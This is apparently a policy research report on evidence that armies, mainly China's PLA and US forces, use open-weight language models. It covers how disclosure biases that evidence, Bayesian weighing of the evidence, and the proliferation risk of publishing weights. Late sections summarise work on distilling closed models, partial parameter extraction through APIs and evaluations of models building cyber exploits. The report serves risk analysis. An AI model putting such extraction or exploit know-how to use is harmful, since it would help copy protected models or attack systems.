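The Air Force launched its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024. About 700,000 people across the Pentagon used it before the Air Force shut it down on 31 December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Air Force never disclosed which models NIPRGPT used, though they reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which are both closed. So although NIPRGPT is one of the most widely used military chatbots on record, it provides no evidence for or against the use of open-weight models.

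The Pentagon replaced NIPRGPT with GenAI.mil, which opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini as its only model. DefenseScoop reported that NIPRGPT's users had three weeks to move their work to the new service. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The service that most American personnel can use therefore runs on closed models.

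In January 2026 an Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that CamoGPT had gone back to being a research tool after the Army opened a service with more than 23 approved commercial models. Months earlier, Doyle's team had hoped to make it a permanent programme. An army can evidently use open-weight models routinely and then move most of its users elsewhere.

Closed models also run on classified American networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was replacing Claude on those networks with other companies' models, including ChatGPT and Grok. Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out because Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief,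 said about 90 percent of the work had moved by September.

A request for a model on an isolated network, like some of the PLA's requests, doesn't by itself prove that the buyer wants open weights.

The dispute may also have made open weights more attractive, since a developer can't withdraw a model that the customer has already downloaded. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Michael said the suppliers included "open source, which is a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). But the Army had already used open-source models, running T0 on classified networks in 2022 and CamoGPT on the secret network since then. Michael may have meant department-wide agreements, or he may not have known about the Army's projects.

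He didn't say which of the eight would supply open-weight models. NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection are the most likely, but Google and OpenAI are also on the list, and both make open-weight and closed models. An announcement that OpenAI has joined a classified network therefore doesn't show whether soldiers there will use ChatGPT or gpt-oss. The Pentagon also didn't disclose start dates or payments, and some of the companies were still settling the details.

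In *Open Models, Closed Environments*, NVIDIA says that the software company Palantir will use NVIDIA's open Nemotron models to build custom models for US agencies on isolated networks. NVIDIA is describing a plan, and its examples are civilian, such as food safety and highways.

| American system | Type of model | Best evidence | Stage it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Open-weight | Paper by Army analysts | Use during one experiment in 2022 |
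| TRACLM | Built on open weights | The same paper | Design |
| CamoGPT | Open-weight | Army engineer and spokesperson | Routine use, then mainly research |
| NIPRGPT | Not disclosed | Air Force spokesperson | Routine use, then closure |
| Defense Llama | Built on open weights | Company statements | Delivery, if the company is right |
| SOFChat | Uses open weights | Meta's statement | Delivery, if Meta is right |
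| EdgeRunner | Built on open weights in published work | Company announcements | Contract and security approval |
| GenAI.mil | Closed | Pentagon officials | Routine use |

### What the usual traces would have suggested

If outsiders had only the kinds of evidence about the American military that they have about the PLA, they would find two detailed papers on fine-tuning, some contract announcements and a few companies publicising their work with Llama. They would probably conclude that American forces were adopting specialised military models and that small contractors were leading the effort.

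In most of the confirmed use, soldiers used ordinary open-weight models that a small team had installed without further training, and a much larger number of people then moved to closed models. The evidence of fine-tuning isn't false, but it would have misled outsiders because fine-tuning gives researchers scores to publish and companies a product to sell, while hosting someone else's model does neither.

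The PLA could easily have its own version of CamoGPT, such as a plain copy of Qwen or DeepSeek that a few engineers installed on a headquarters network, and the published notices and papers would reveal little about it. But the comparison is limited, because American forces can buy the strongest closed models from domestic companies. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the PLA has less reason to move away from open ones.

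### Other countries

The evidence from South Korea is a university paper, *SALUTE* (2026), which describes a defence model that researchers at Korea University built using public American doctrine, government documents and ten years of defence news. The paper is evidence of design work by civilians, but it doesn't show that South Korean forces wanted the model. The researchers probably chose American material because it is easy to download, since TRAC's researchers found that collecting Army manuals took only simple scripts.

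*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a NATO exploratory team that recently finished its work and a longer-running NATO research group on military uses. The exploratory team stressed that chatbots must understand military jargon, the same problem that led to TRACLM. These groups are evidence of interest among researchers in the alliance, but this evidence doesn't identify an army that uses a particular model.

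France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, which is good evidence of a contract but does not prove open-weight use. Mistral publishes the weights of some models and keeps others for paying customers, and it can install either kind on a customer's servers. The US Army's records are clearer, because they list Mistral 7B as TRACLM's base model and Mistral as one of the sources of CamoGPT's open models.

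According to news reports in March 2025, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. The unit could have trained the model from scratch or started from downloaded weights, so the reports are evidence only of interest in language models in general.

The Russian example is the LAMEHUG malware. Even if the attribution to Russia is correct, that one operation doesn't show whether Russian units use open-weight models for planning or office work.

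The American cases don't show whether the armed forces of Ukraine, India or Taiwan use open-weight models. All three countries have capable software engineers and good reasons to keep military data off foreign servers, but that isn't evidence of adoption. Their forces could also have adopted such models without making English-language headlines. Placing any of them at a particular stage would be a guess without a named military user and a named model.

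### How disclosure shapes the picture

Public evidence shows different stages of adoption in China and the United States. The PLA has posted many detailed procurement requests, but outsiders seldom learn what happened next. The Pentagon also advertises many purchases, but the most useful American evidence comes from people who run or use the systems. China would look like the heavier user in a count of requests, and the United States would in a count of confirmed users, but neither count measures how much each military relies on open-weight models.

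American procurement law also leaves gaps in the public record. Federal agencies must advertise many contracts and publish awards, but defence awards reach the public database after a 90-day delay. The Space Force bought EdgeRunner's software through the Tradewinds marketplace, where officials choose from products the Pentagon has already assessed. Buyers there don't need to publish a new request, so the public may first learn of a purchase when the company announces it.

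European Union governments must advertise many defence contracts across the bloc, but they can exempt purchases that are for intelligence work or would reveal essential secrets. Once a ministry has signed a framework agreement like France's, it can generally place individual orders without advertising each one. Ukraine has an open procurement system but exempted many defence purchases from it during the war. Russia has moved much of its military buying into closed tenders.

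The Pentagon's public budget papers let Congress and the public follow large programmes over several years, but they are less useful for open-weight models because a small team hosting free software may not need a separate budget line. Freedom of information law could help more. Anyone can ask the US Army for CamoGPT's usage figures or list of models, though officials can withhold classified material and trade secrets. China's rules on open government information don't cover the PLA. India's information law is strong but exempts the state defence research organisation, which would be an obvious place to look for a military language model.

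Press access produces evidence that officials would not volunteer. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, and complained that GenAI.mil couldn't yet run agents or connect to an inbox. Reporters also learned that the Army had blocked NIPRGPT in April 2025 over security and data concerns. PLA officers cannot complain to journalists as freely, and in Israel a military censor can stop reports on security matters. The public is therefore much more likely to learn about a failed military chatbot in the United States than in China or Israel.

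Language also affects which armed forces get studied. American think tanks employ people who read Chinese and have spent years collecting PLA documents. Far fewer English-language studies draw on Korean, Hebrew or Ukrainian tenders, and keyword lists built for Chinese notices don't work for them. Indian defence tenders are mostly in English, so a comparable search would be fairly easy. Taiwan's are in Chinese, so researchers could adapt the existing lists by replacing simplified characters with traditional ones and mainland technical terms with local ones.

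## Where the kinds of evidence agree, conflict and mislead

People publish evidence about military use of open-weight models for different reasons, such as a PLA buyer seeking bids or a software company seeking customers. The table compares what each kind of evidence can prove and how it tends to mislead. The delays in the table run from the event to the publication of the evidence.

| Evidence | Latest stage it can prove | Typical delay | Main source of error | Who gains from exaggeration |
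|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and speeches from inside a force | Interest | Days to months | Readers mistake one officer's opinion for policy | Officers with a project to promote |
| Research papers | Design | Months to two years | Weak tests, and prototypes that nobody adopts | Authors who need publications and grants |
| Patents | Design | Up to 18 months after filing | Lists of models that the inventors never ran | Applicants seeking promotion or tax relief |
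| Requests | Request | Almost none | Repeat notices and failed tenders | Suppliers whose features get into the specification |
| Award notices | Contract | Weeks | False claims in bids, and no record of the final model | Winning bidders |
| Company statements | Delivery | Days to a year | Vague wording about customers and models | Sellers |
| Recovered software | Use, or routine use if it contains logs | Weeks after discovery | Doubt about who ran it | Security firms and the victim's government |
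| Users' accounts and records | Routine use, or military effect with a fair comparison | One to two years in the American cases | Counts that include people who tried a tool once | Managers who want funding |
| Foreign officials' statements | Any stage, if the officials show their evidence | Unknown | Hidden sources | Officials who want support for a policy |

Researchers also add delays. Haver's DeepSeek count was about three weeks old when Recorded Future published it, while the newest notices Probasco and colleagues used were more than a year old at publication.

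### What the evidence establishes about the PLA

Good evidence shows that the PLA has reached the first four stages with open-weight models. Its researchers have written about them and designed systems around them, its buyers have requested them by name, and companies have won contracts for tools based on DeepSeek. Delivery is probable, mainly because the software company TRS named two military universities as customers in its annual report. No public evidence shows that the PLA uses the models routinely or that they have had a military effect.

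The different kinds of evidence agree best on timing. During 2025 DeepSeek became common in requests, papers, patents and product announcements. The people who wrote these mostly worked separately, so they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. But they had all seen the publicity about R1, so their agreement shows that DeepSeek had become the usual model to name, and is weaker evidence that they were running it.

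The papers and requests agree less about where the base models come from. Papers by authors with military ties often feature American models such as Llama and GPT-3.5, while recent requests name Chinese ones. The delay in publishing papers probably explains much of this difference. The requests are the better guide to what PLA units want now.

Papers and requests also differ in the uses they describe for the models. Many of the papers concern jamming, drones and targeting, but the requests repeatedly mention translation, documents, medical records and software development. The requests are probably closer to what the PLA will try first, because a buyer has to find money and a supplier, while a researcher can propose an ambitious weapon without either.

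The evidence from contracts became a little weaker in February 2026, when the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials. The company had been Cheung and Lau's main example of a private firm that won DeepSeek-related work. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes such violations as common enough in PLA procurement. The ban doesn't prove that the company misrepresented its DeepSeek products, but an award shows only which bid the buyer chose, and that bid may contain false claims. The ban could also mislead anyone tracking the company's awards, because a gap in 2026 wouldn't mean the PLA had lost interest in its products.

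### The "150" references

On 17 June 2025 Haver reported more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement documents from the PLA and the arms industry, and warned that the total included repeats. Six days later Reuters published an interview with an unnamed senior US State Department official. In the version the Taipei Times carried, the official said that procurement records from the PLA and the arms industry referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times. The story contains no warning about repeats, and Reuters could not verify the figure.

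Nobody has shown that the official got the number from Haver, but the two statements gave the same figure for the same two groups of buyers within a week. The other counts of DeepSeek notices show that separate searches seldom agree so closely, so it seems likely that both figures came from the same source. Recorded Future has government customers, and the State Department may have seen the research before it was published. The official could also have relied on a search by the US government.

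The official's wording was accurate in that "referenced" doesn't mean "bought", but a reader who doesn't know about the repeats could imagine 150 contracts. If each document mentioned DeepSeek three times on average, and each project had two documents, 150 references would come from 50 documents and 25 projects. Those averages are guesses, but 50 documents would be compatible with the "dozens of distinct procurement documents" that Cheung and Lau found over a somewhat later period.

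Senior Colonel Zhang Xiaogang, the spokesman for China's defence ministry, responded to the story on 26 June by saying, "We object to any slander and smear against the Chinese side." The state newspaper China Daily called this a refutation in *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025), but the rebuttal quoted there contains no evidence against the story. Zhang didn't address the procurement notices, which Chinese military buyers and arms firms had published themselves. The ministry would probably have objected whether the story was true or false, so the denial is almost no evidence either way.

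Jiang's article also repeated the figure and mentioned that Reuters hadn't verified it. By then "150" had appeared in three places in ten days, perhaps all from a single search.

### Claims from officials who don't show their evidence

The State Department official also said that DeepSeek's help for the Chinese military went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. If so, DeepSeek knew about at least some of the military use and took part in it, which could not be established from downloads alone. But the official didn't name an institution or describe a service. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices or its chips.

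The official may have had excellent intelligence, but outsiders can't tell, and an official in a government that restricts chip sales to China has a reason to present the strongest case. Even one detail that others could check, such as the name of an institute or the month of a contract, would help.

The Pentagon used more cautious language in its December 2025 annual report to Congress on China's military. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*, Pentagon officials wrote that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate" private companies' recent advances in AI. Having an opportunity is a much earlier stage than receiving services. The two statements are compatible because the Pentagon was describing progress in 2024, before R1 was released.

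The House committees' claim about Zhipu is more specific than either. IANS reports that an annex identifies the visitors to Zhipu's headquarters as people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The committees believe the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company.

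IANS doesn't explain how the committees learned of the visits or identified the visitors. The unclassified annex probably has little room to do so, since the table of contents published by the House Homeland Security Committee shows it starting on the same page as the next annex. The report also has a classified annex, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists classified briefings to the chairmen among the sources of their findings. The evidence about Zhipu may therefore be secret.

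The method matters because different methods fail in different ways. Phone location data might place an officer in the right building but the wrong company's office. An informant at Zhipu might know who attended a meeting but be wrong about their unit. If several methods agreed, "moderate confidence" would seem rather low.

American intelligence agencies use confidence levels to describe how good their sources and reasoning are, so "moderate confidence" doesn't mean a probability of, say, 60 percent. It usually means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources but lacks enough corroboration for "high" confidence. The agencies express probability separately, with words that have fixed ranges. Recorded Future follows the same standard, so Haver's "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. The committees are not intelligence agencies,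 and IANS doesn't report whether they used "moderate confidence" in this technical sense.

Even a proven channel between the bureau and Zhipu wouldn't show that the bureau uses GLM. The bureau can download Zhipu's open-weight models without visiting the company, so repeated visits would make more sense if it wanted something that isn't in the public files, such as technical support, custom training or early access to an unreleased model. The officers might also have been checking Zhipu's security.

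### Missing documents

The notices that outsiders can read are a biased sample of what the PLA buys. Probasco and colleagues had only unclassified requests, many of which the PLA publishes to attract new commercial suppliers. Their sample therefore probably overrepresents small software projects and underrepresents sensitive intelligence systems. This makes it hard to tell whether the PLA uses open-weight models mainly for office work or whether office work is just what it is willing to advertise.

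Old notices also disappear, as CSET's have. Someone who started collecting today would find more notices from this year than from 2023 and might mistake the difference for growth. The best protection is to save notices soon after they appear and compare only those collected in the same way, so groups that started years ago have an advantage.

China has also restricted foreign access to some databases that researchers use. The 2023 restrictions covered patents, procurement documents and academic journals, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in beSpacific's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box*. The University of California, San Diego, for example, told its researchers that they would lose access to five databases from CNKI, China's main academic database, on 1 April 2023, according to Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study.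 Here’s why* (2023).

The losses included dissertations and conference papers. Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023), a Reuters story, adds that users abroad could no longer open Qichacha and TianYanCha, two databases of Chinese companies. All of these are useful for tracking military AI. A dissertation may spend a hundred pages on a system that a journal article covers in six, and company records can show who owns an obscure contractor.

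Researchers told The China Project in 2023 that they had been able to continue their work despite the restrictions (*Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*). Haver's sources in 2025 included papers from Chinese command-and-control conferences in 2023 and 2024, so someone could still get at least some of the conference material. But access now probably varies more between groups, which is another reason their results might differ.

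Earlier research seems to have helped prompt the restrictions on databases. Schneider and Zhang (2023), writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, quote the Journal's report that the campaign to restrict databases "began in earnest" after studies based on public information alarmed senior officials. The studies' subjects included military-civil fusion and the PLA's semiconductor purchases. A well-publicised study of military chatbots could lead to further restrictions.

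Access can change without an announcement. California Insider's *China's Reverse Firewall* reported that the websites of several Chinese ministries had become unreachable from many places abroad, apparently because they were blocking foreign addresses. The ministries it named were civilian. If the PLA's procurement sites did the same, a foreign program that collects notices would record a sudden drop in them, which could be mistaken for a drop in military demand.

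### Looking for famous names

Researchers mostly search for models they have heard of. Haver, for example, compared references to DeepSeek with references to ChatGLM and Qwen. Searching by name misses less famous models, contractors' own brand names and the many notices that mention only a "large model". It can also reinforce itself, because news coverage of DeepSeek leads researchers to search for it, and their findings lead to more coverage.

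One could measure the problem by reading a random sample of, say, 500 notices that mention a "large model". If only 40 named any model, counts by name would cover a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of the demand. The sample would also show which lesser-known models the usual searches miss.

Researchers also choose which notices to describe. McFaul and Bresnick published their article two days before a House committee was due to discuss bills on chip exports, so its examples may not be typical of what the PLA requests.

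### Reading Chinese military writing

Articles by PLA authors can mislead foreign readers, who often can't tell how much authority the author has. The classic case is *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two PLA colonels. A 2002 English edition from a publisher in Panama added the subtitle "China's Master Plan to Destroy America", although the colonels were giving their own views. Haver likewise notes that the sources for *Artificial Eyes* don't necessarily represent official PLA policy.

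Foreign analysts can also pay too much attention to the PLA's ambitions. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, argued in 2019 that the PLA's writing for its own members contains much criticism of its failings, which outsiders often overlook. A CSET review of dozens of Chinese journal articles similarly found that China's leaders expect AI to be central to future wars, while many of the country's defence experts see serious obstacles.

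A single article can support either view. In February 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that tools like ChatGPT could greatly improve the intelligence that commanders receive, but warned in the same article that the tools' limits could have catastrophic consequences. In August 2024, writers in PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, thought that language models could write intelligence briefs and predict changes on the battlefield, but couldn't replace current intelligence because they are limited to their training data. Retrieval partly answers that objection by giving a model access to new reports.

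Some Chinese articles on military AI are about the United States. In May 2024 a researcher at the Academy's War Research Institute described an American project to use generative AI for OSINT. A keyword search would find the article and might count it as a sign of PLA interest. That would be fair, but it would be a mistake to count the project itself as a PLA programme.

### Could some of the evidence be fake?

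According to the Pentagon's report, China used official social media accounts, and proxy accounts that impersonated Taiwanese citizens, to exaggerate its military strength during exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024. Social media campaigns are weak evidence about whether it also exaggerates in purchasing documents.

Haver warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to mislead foreign analysts. One reason is that Chinese military researchers fear the same thing, and in 2023 listed fake technical documents among the ways a rival might deceive them. Another is that NORINCO's Ordnance Academy filed a patent application in April 2024 that proposed using OpenAI's video model Sora for "cognitive warfare". OpenAI didn't release Sora to the public until that December, so the inventors were probably describing a possible use. Haver's evidence shows motive and interest,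 but includes no forged notice or paper about military AI.

Forging a tender would be awkward because real companies might bid for it, and somebody would have to answer their questions and eventually announce a result. Publishing a misleading research paper would be easier, and keeping a real project secret would be easier still. The PLA might use deception to look stronger and deter an enemy, or to look weaker so that foreign governments see less reason to restrict exports.

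Ordinary commercial dishonesty is a more immediate concern, since the PLA has punished 100 Trust for it. A company can mislead foreign researchers without meaning to, because the claims it invents for a buyer may also appear on its website. To check for either kind of deception, researchers can look for the routine records that a real project tends to produce, such as corrections to a tender, job advertisements for installers and later repair requests.

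### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, helps show how much a document should change a judgment. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a military chatbot is in use. The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 similar projects, 100 are in use, so the analyst starts with a probability of 10 percent.

The analyst then finds a tender. Researchers would find one for half of the systems in use and for 30 percent of the others, which include failed projects and systems that are still only planned. That gives 50 systems in use and 270 others, so about 16 percent of the systems with a visible tender are in use. The tender raises the probability only slightly because buyers also publish tenders for projects that never put a system into use.

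Next the analyst finds an acceptance record, in which the buyer signs for a finished system. Suppose that among projects with a tender, such a record exists for 60 percent of the 50 whose system is in use and 4 percent of the 270 whose system isn't, making it fifteen times as likely for a system in use. That gives 30 systems in use and about 10.8 that aren't, so the probability that this system is in use is now about 74 percent. Some buyers accept a system and then stop using it, which keeps the probability from being higher.

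The calculation is quicker with odds. The analyst starts at 1 to 9, multiplies by 5/3 for the tender (0.5 divided by 0.3) and by 15 for the acceptance record, and gets 25 to 9.

| What the analyst has | Probability that the system is in use |
|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 10% |
| A search that found no tender | 7% |
| One tender | 16% |
| One tender and an acceptance record | 74% |
| Five articles about one tender, wrongly counted as five tenders | 59% |

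The result also depends on the analyst's initial estimate. Another analyst who thinks that 30 percent of such projects are in use would reach 42 percent after the tender and 91 percent after the acceptance record. The two analysts' estimates differ widely after the tender, but much less after the acceptance record, which is better evidence.

The last row of the table shows how copied reports can distort the estimate. The analyst may multiply by 5/3 for each article only if each adds new information. Five articles about one tender don't, so the correct estimate is still 16 percent. Counting a strong item twice is even more damaging. If the analyst did this with the acceptance record, perhaps because the contractor and a trade magazine both described it, the estimate would rise from 74 to almost 98 percent.

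The news coverage of DeepSeek and the cyber range is one example. On 21 November 2026, IANS reported that the July notice "described what the military wanted to buy". The same day, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), which ChinaTechNews.com adapted from an agency feed, opened with the statement that China's military was "actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for cyber training. An analyst who filed the first article under requests and the second under use would have counted one notice as evidence for two stages.

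Other reports overlap only partly. The distillation cases Reuters added to the Jamestown Foundation's are new evidence, and Reuters' checking should slightly increase confidence in the Foundation's cases. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), another ChinaTechNews article, only repeats the Reuters review, so it shouldn't change the estimate.

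## What adoption evidence says about proliferation risk

Even proof that an army relied on an open-weight model every day wouldn't show that publishing the model had made anyone less safe, because the army might have got the same results from another model or from clerks. Judging a release requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and adoption evidence covers only what happened.

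### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies, such as web search. Suppose an army's staff go from translating 1,000 pages a day by hand to 5,000 with a newly released model. If they could have translated 4,600 with the next-best model, the release accounts for only 400 of the 4,000 extra pages a day.

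Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that existed before open models. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, which covered subjects such as phishing and disinformation but not armed forces, and found that six had left the analysis incomplete.

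Some of the researchers worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open models and so had an interest in the answer. They still found considerable marginal risk from faked sexual images of real people, but low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws. They also warn that the method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks of publishing against the benefits.

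### From use to harm

Four things must be true before an army's use of a model shows that the release increased danger.

| Step | What would support it | What the public evidence contains |
|---|---|---|
| The army used the model | Logs or users' accounts | CamoGPT in the US Army and, if the attribution is right, LAMEHUG in Russia. For the PLA, contracts and probable delivery |
| The use brought a military benefit | Performance figures with a fair comparison | Meta's unexplained speed claims for SOFChat, and nothing for the PLA |
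| The army had no equal substitute | Tests of the other models available at the time | A few American tests, and none for the PLA's projects |
| The benefit led to harm | An operation that hurt its victims more because of the model | No confirmed military case |

Outsiders could make the most progress on whether other models could have replaced the one an army adopted, because they can download those models and test them on the same task without access to the army's internal information. The US Army's TRACLM tests did something close to this. Two general open-weight models did about as well as TRACLM on the Army exam questions, so the Army would have lost very little on this test if any one of the three had never existed.

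The harm from military adoption depends partly on which army benefits. A Ukrainian unit that uses an open-weight model to read captured Russian documents faster gains a military advantage, but Ukraine's allies would be unlikely to consider that a proliferation risk.

### What ChatBIT's authors could have used instead

The alternatives to the first LLaMA depended on when work on ChatBIT began. In the spring of 2023, ChatBIT could have been built on BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, including Chinese, or on ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese model about half ChatBIT's size. By the end of that September, Baichuan-13B and Qwen-14B, two Chinese models of about the same size as ChatBIT, were also available. By October, the military contractor DataExa was advertising a platform with ChatGLM and BLOOM as well as Llama.

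A Chinese model might have suited the team better. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers saw Llama's shortage of Chinese-language training data as a weakness for military work. The team may have picked LLaMA simply because so many other researchers were fine-tuning it and sharing their methods.

The PLA could also have paid to train a new model. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing used to train the whole Llama 2 family at 3.3 million chip-hours, or about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices, not counting staff, data and failed attempts. That is far more than a university team would spend on a chatbot, but a small sum for a major military power.

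However, Llama's release may have helped create its substitutes. Stanford's researchers found that many Chinese laboratories built on it in those years, so the alternatives might have come later or been worse if Meta had kept the weights private. An estimate of Llama's effect that assumes the same Chinese models would have existed without it will be too low. The error may not be large, since Tsinghua University had already released GLM-130B, a much bigger model for Chinese and English, in 2022.

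On this evidence, Llama probably saved ChatBIT's developers some work, and perhaps a few months. It's hard to infer a significant increase in danger from that, especially when nobody has shown that ChatBIT was useful.

### What American restraint could have changed in 2025

By 2025 PLA buyers were asking for DeepSeek and Qwen, and an American company couldn't take those models away by withholding its own weights. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100 chips named DeepSeek-70B, which was probably a retrained Llama, so that option might not have existed if Meta had withheld Llama's weights. But the laboratory also named Qwen-32B, and DeepSeek had published a retrained version of that model too.

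American companies had more influence over Chinese models through the chips and hosted access they sold than through open weights. Chinese developers distilled hosted American models, so stricter control of accounts might have slowed them down. McFaul and Bresnick point out that developers trained many of the models the PLA requested, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed chips. American companies can have this influence whether or not anyone in the United States publishes weights.

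DeepSeek's and Alibaba's release decisions were therefore the ones that mattered, and even these may have made little difference to the PLA. A Chinese company that kept its weights off the internet could still install them on a military network under contract. Publishing the weights makes adoption easier, since any contractor can then build on the model without asking. Publication probably matters more for foreign armies, which a Chinese company may be unable or unwilling to serve.

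An American open-weight model would help the PLA mainly if it did something better than any model China already had. LLaMA arguably did in early 2023, at least among models small enough for a university to fine-tune. An American open-weight model that trails the best Chinese ones today would not meet that condition.

### The case that open release spreads military capability

In 2024 Cheung wrote that the PLA's work with Llama showed the problems of a "trust-based approach" to publishing technology, and that such work was improving China's defence capabilities. His examples show that Meta couldn't control what people did with its weights. They are much weaker evidence that China's capabilities were improving, because they come from papers and simulations. The best example is AVIC's radar-jamming study, which suggests that a language model helped in a simulation. Someone would have to repeat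 the study with Qwen or ChatGLM to learn whether Llama 2 was necessary.

McFaul and Bresnick argue more broadly that the PLA will benefit from advances in China's civilian AI industry, by contracting with companies that haven't traditionally supplied the military and by adopting open models such as DeepSeek's. If so, each improvement in a Chinese open-weight model is available to the PLA within hours of publication. The procurement notices are evidence that PLA units want these models, but they don't show how much the units gained from them. McFaul and Bresnick use their argument to support limits on chips rather than on publishing weights.

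In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) also worry about proliferation, but don't single out open weights. They think the policy debate has focused on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armies already use AI. Developers train commercial models on people's personal information, some of it bought from data brokers. An adversary could use such a model, or data extracted from it, to help track people and choose targets.

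This danger applies to closed models too, because an attacker can recover some training data by querying the model. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore call the case for limiting weight releases "unsubstantiated". They would rather remove personal data from training sets and, if necessary, keep military systems separate from commercial models.

The adoption evidence supports only part of Khlaaf and colleagues' argument. PLA buyers have asked for help analysing flight paths and images, the kind of use they have in mind. But none of the published descriptions of the PLA's notices mentions personal data inside a model, and NORINCO proposed in its patent to add the army's own intelligence. Khlaaf and colleagues' main examples of harm, the Israeli targeting systems Gospel and Lavender, relied on personal data, but as they acknowledge, neither is a foundation model, the broad class that includes language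 models. An army looking for a particular person would usually learn more from phone records than from the incomplete information a language model retains from the internet.

### Closed models also leak

Khlaaf and colleagues go further and say that attackers can extract a closed model's parameters through its API. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the papers they cite for this, describes extracting only some of the parameters. Distillation is the more practical way to copy an ability, as the PLA unit with the code summariser found for one narrow task.

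A White House memo said that distilled models fall short of the originals. The blog post *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes this with tests of Zhipu's GLM 5.1, which was allegedly distilled from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 did better than Opus on ten simulated break-ins, one of which reproduced an account takeover at a major American bank. A model that only imitated Opus shouldn't beat it, so if the allegation is true, Zhipu must have added something. That makes it less likely that Zhipu would have fallen far behind without access to American models.

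Distillation is still slower than downloading the weights, and the provider may notice it and close the accounts involved. Keeping weights private can therefore delay the spread of an ability even if it can't prevent it, and the length of the delay matters a lot.

### How far behind open models are

Evaluators estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding an older closed model with similar scores. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026. It performed like Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short hacking tasks and like Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. That puts it four to seven months behind. CAISI is the American government's AI testing centre, based at the standards agency NIST. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's hacking ability to Opus 4.6,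 and placed its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

GLM-5.2 didn't lead for long. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which CAISI ranked above every earlier open-weight model for cyber work. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry estimated a longer lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

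| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Estimated lag in cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months, from the release dates |
| CAISI, as reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

When two careful groups differ by two or three months on one model, a small change in the gap doesn't mean much. AISI's two figures are the better evidence that the gap has narrowed because the same organisation produced both, although their ranges overlap. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee wrote in November that one could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. CAISI's estimate supports that claim, but Barry's doesn't.

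### Zhipu's newest model

The committees relied partly on a September report from an unnamed American developer. The report found that Zhipu's latest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The description fits *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic, the maker of Mythos, published on 29 September. Its co-author Cole McFaul evidently also co-wrote the CSET procurement studies.

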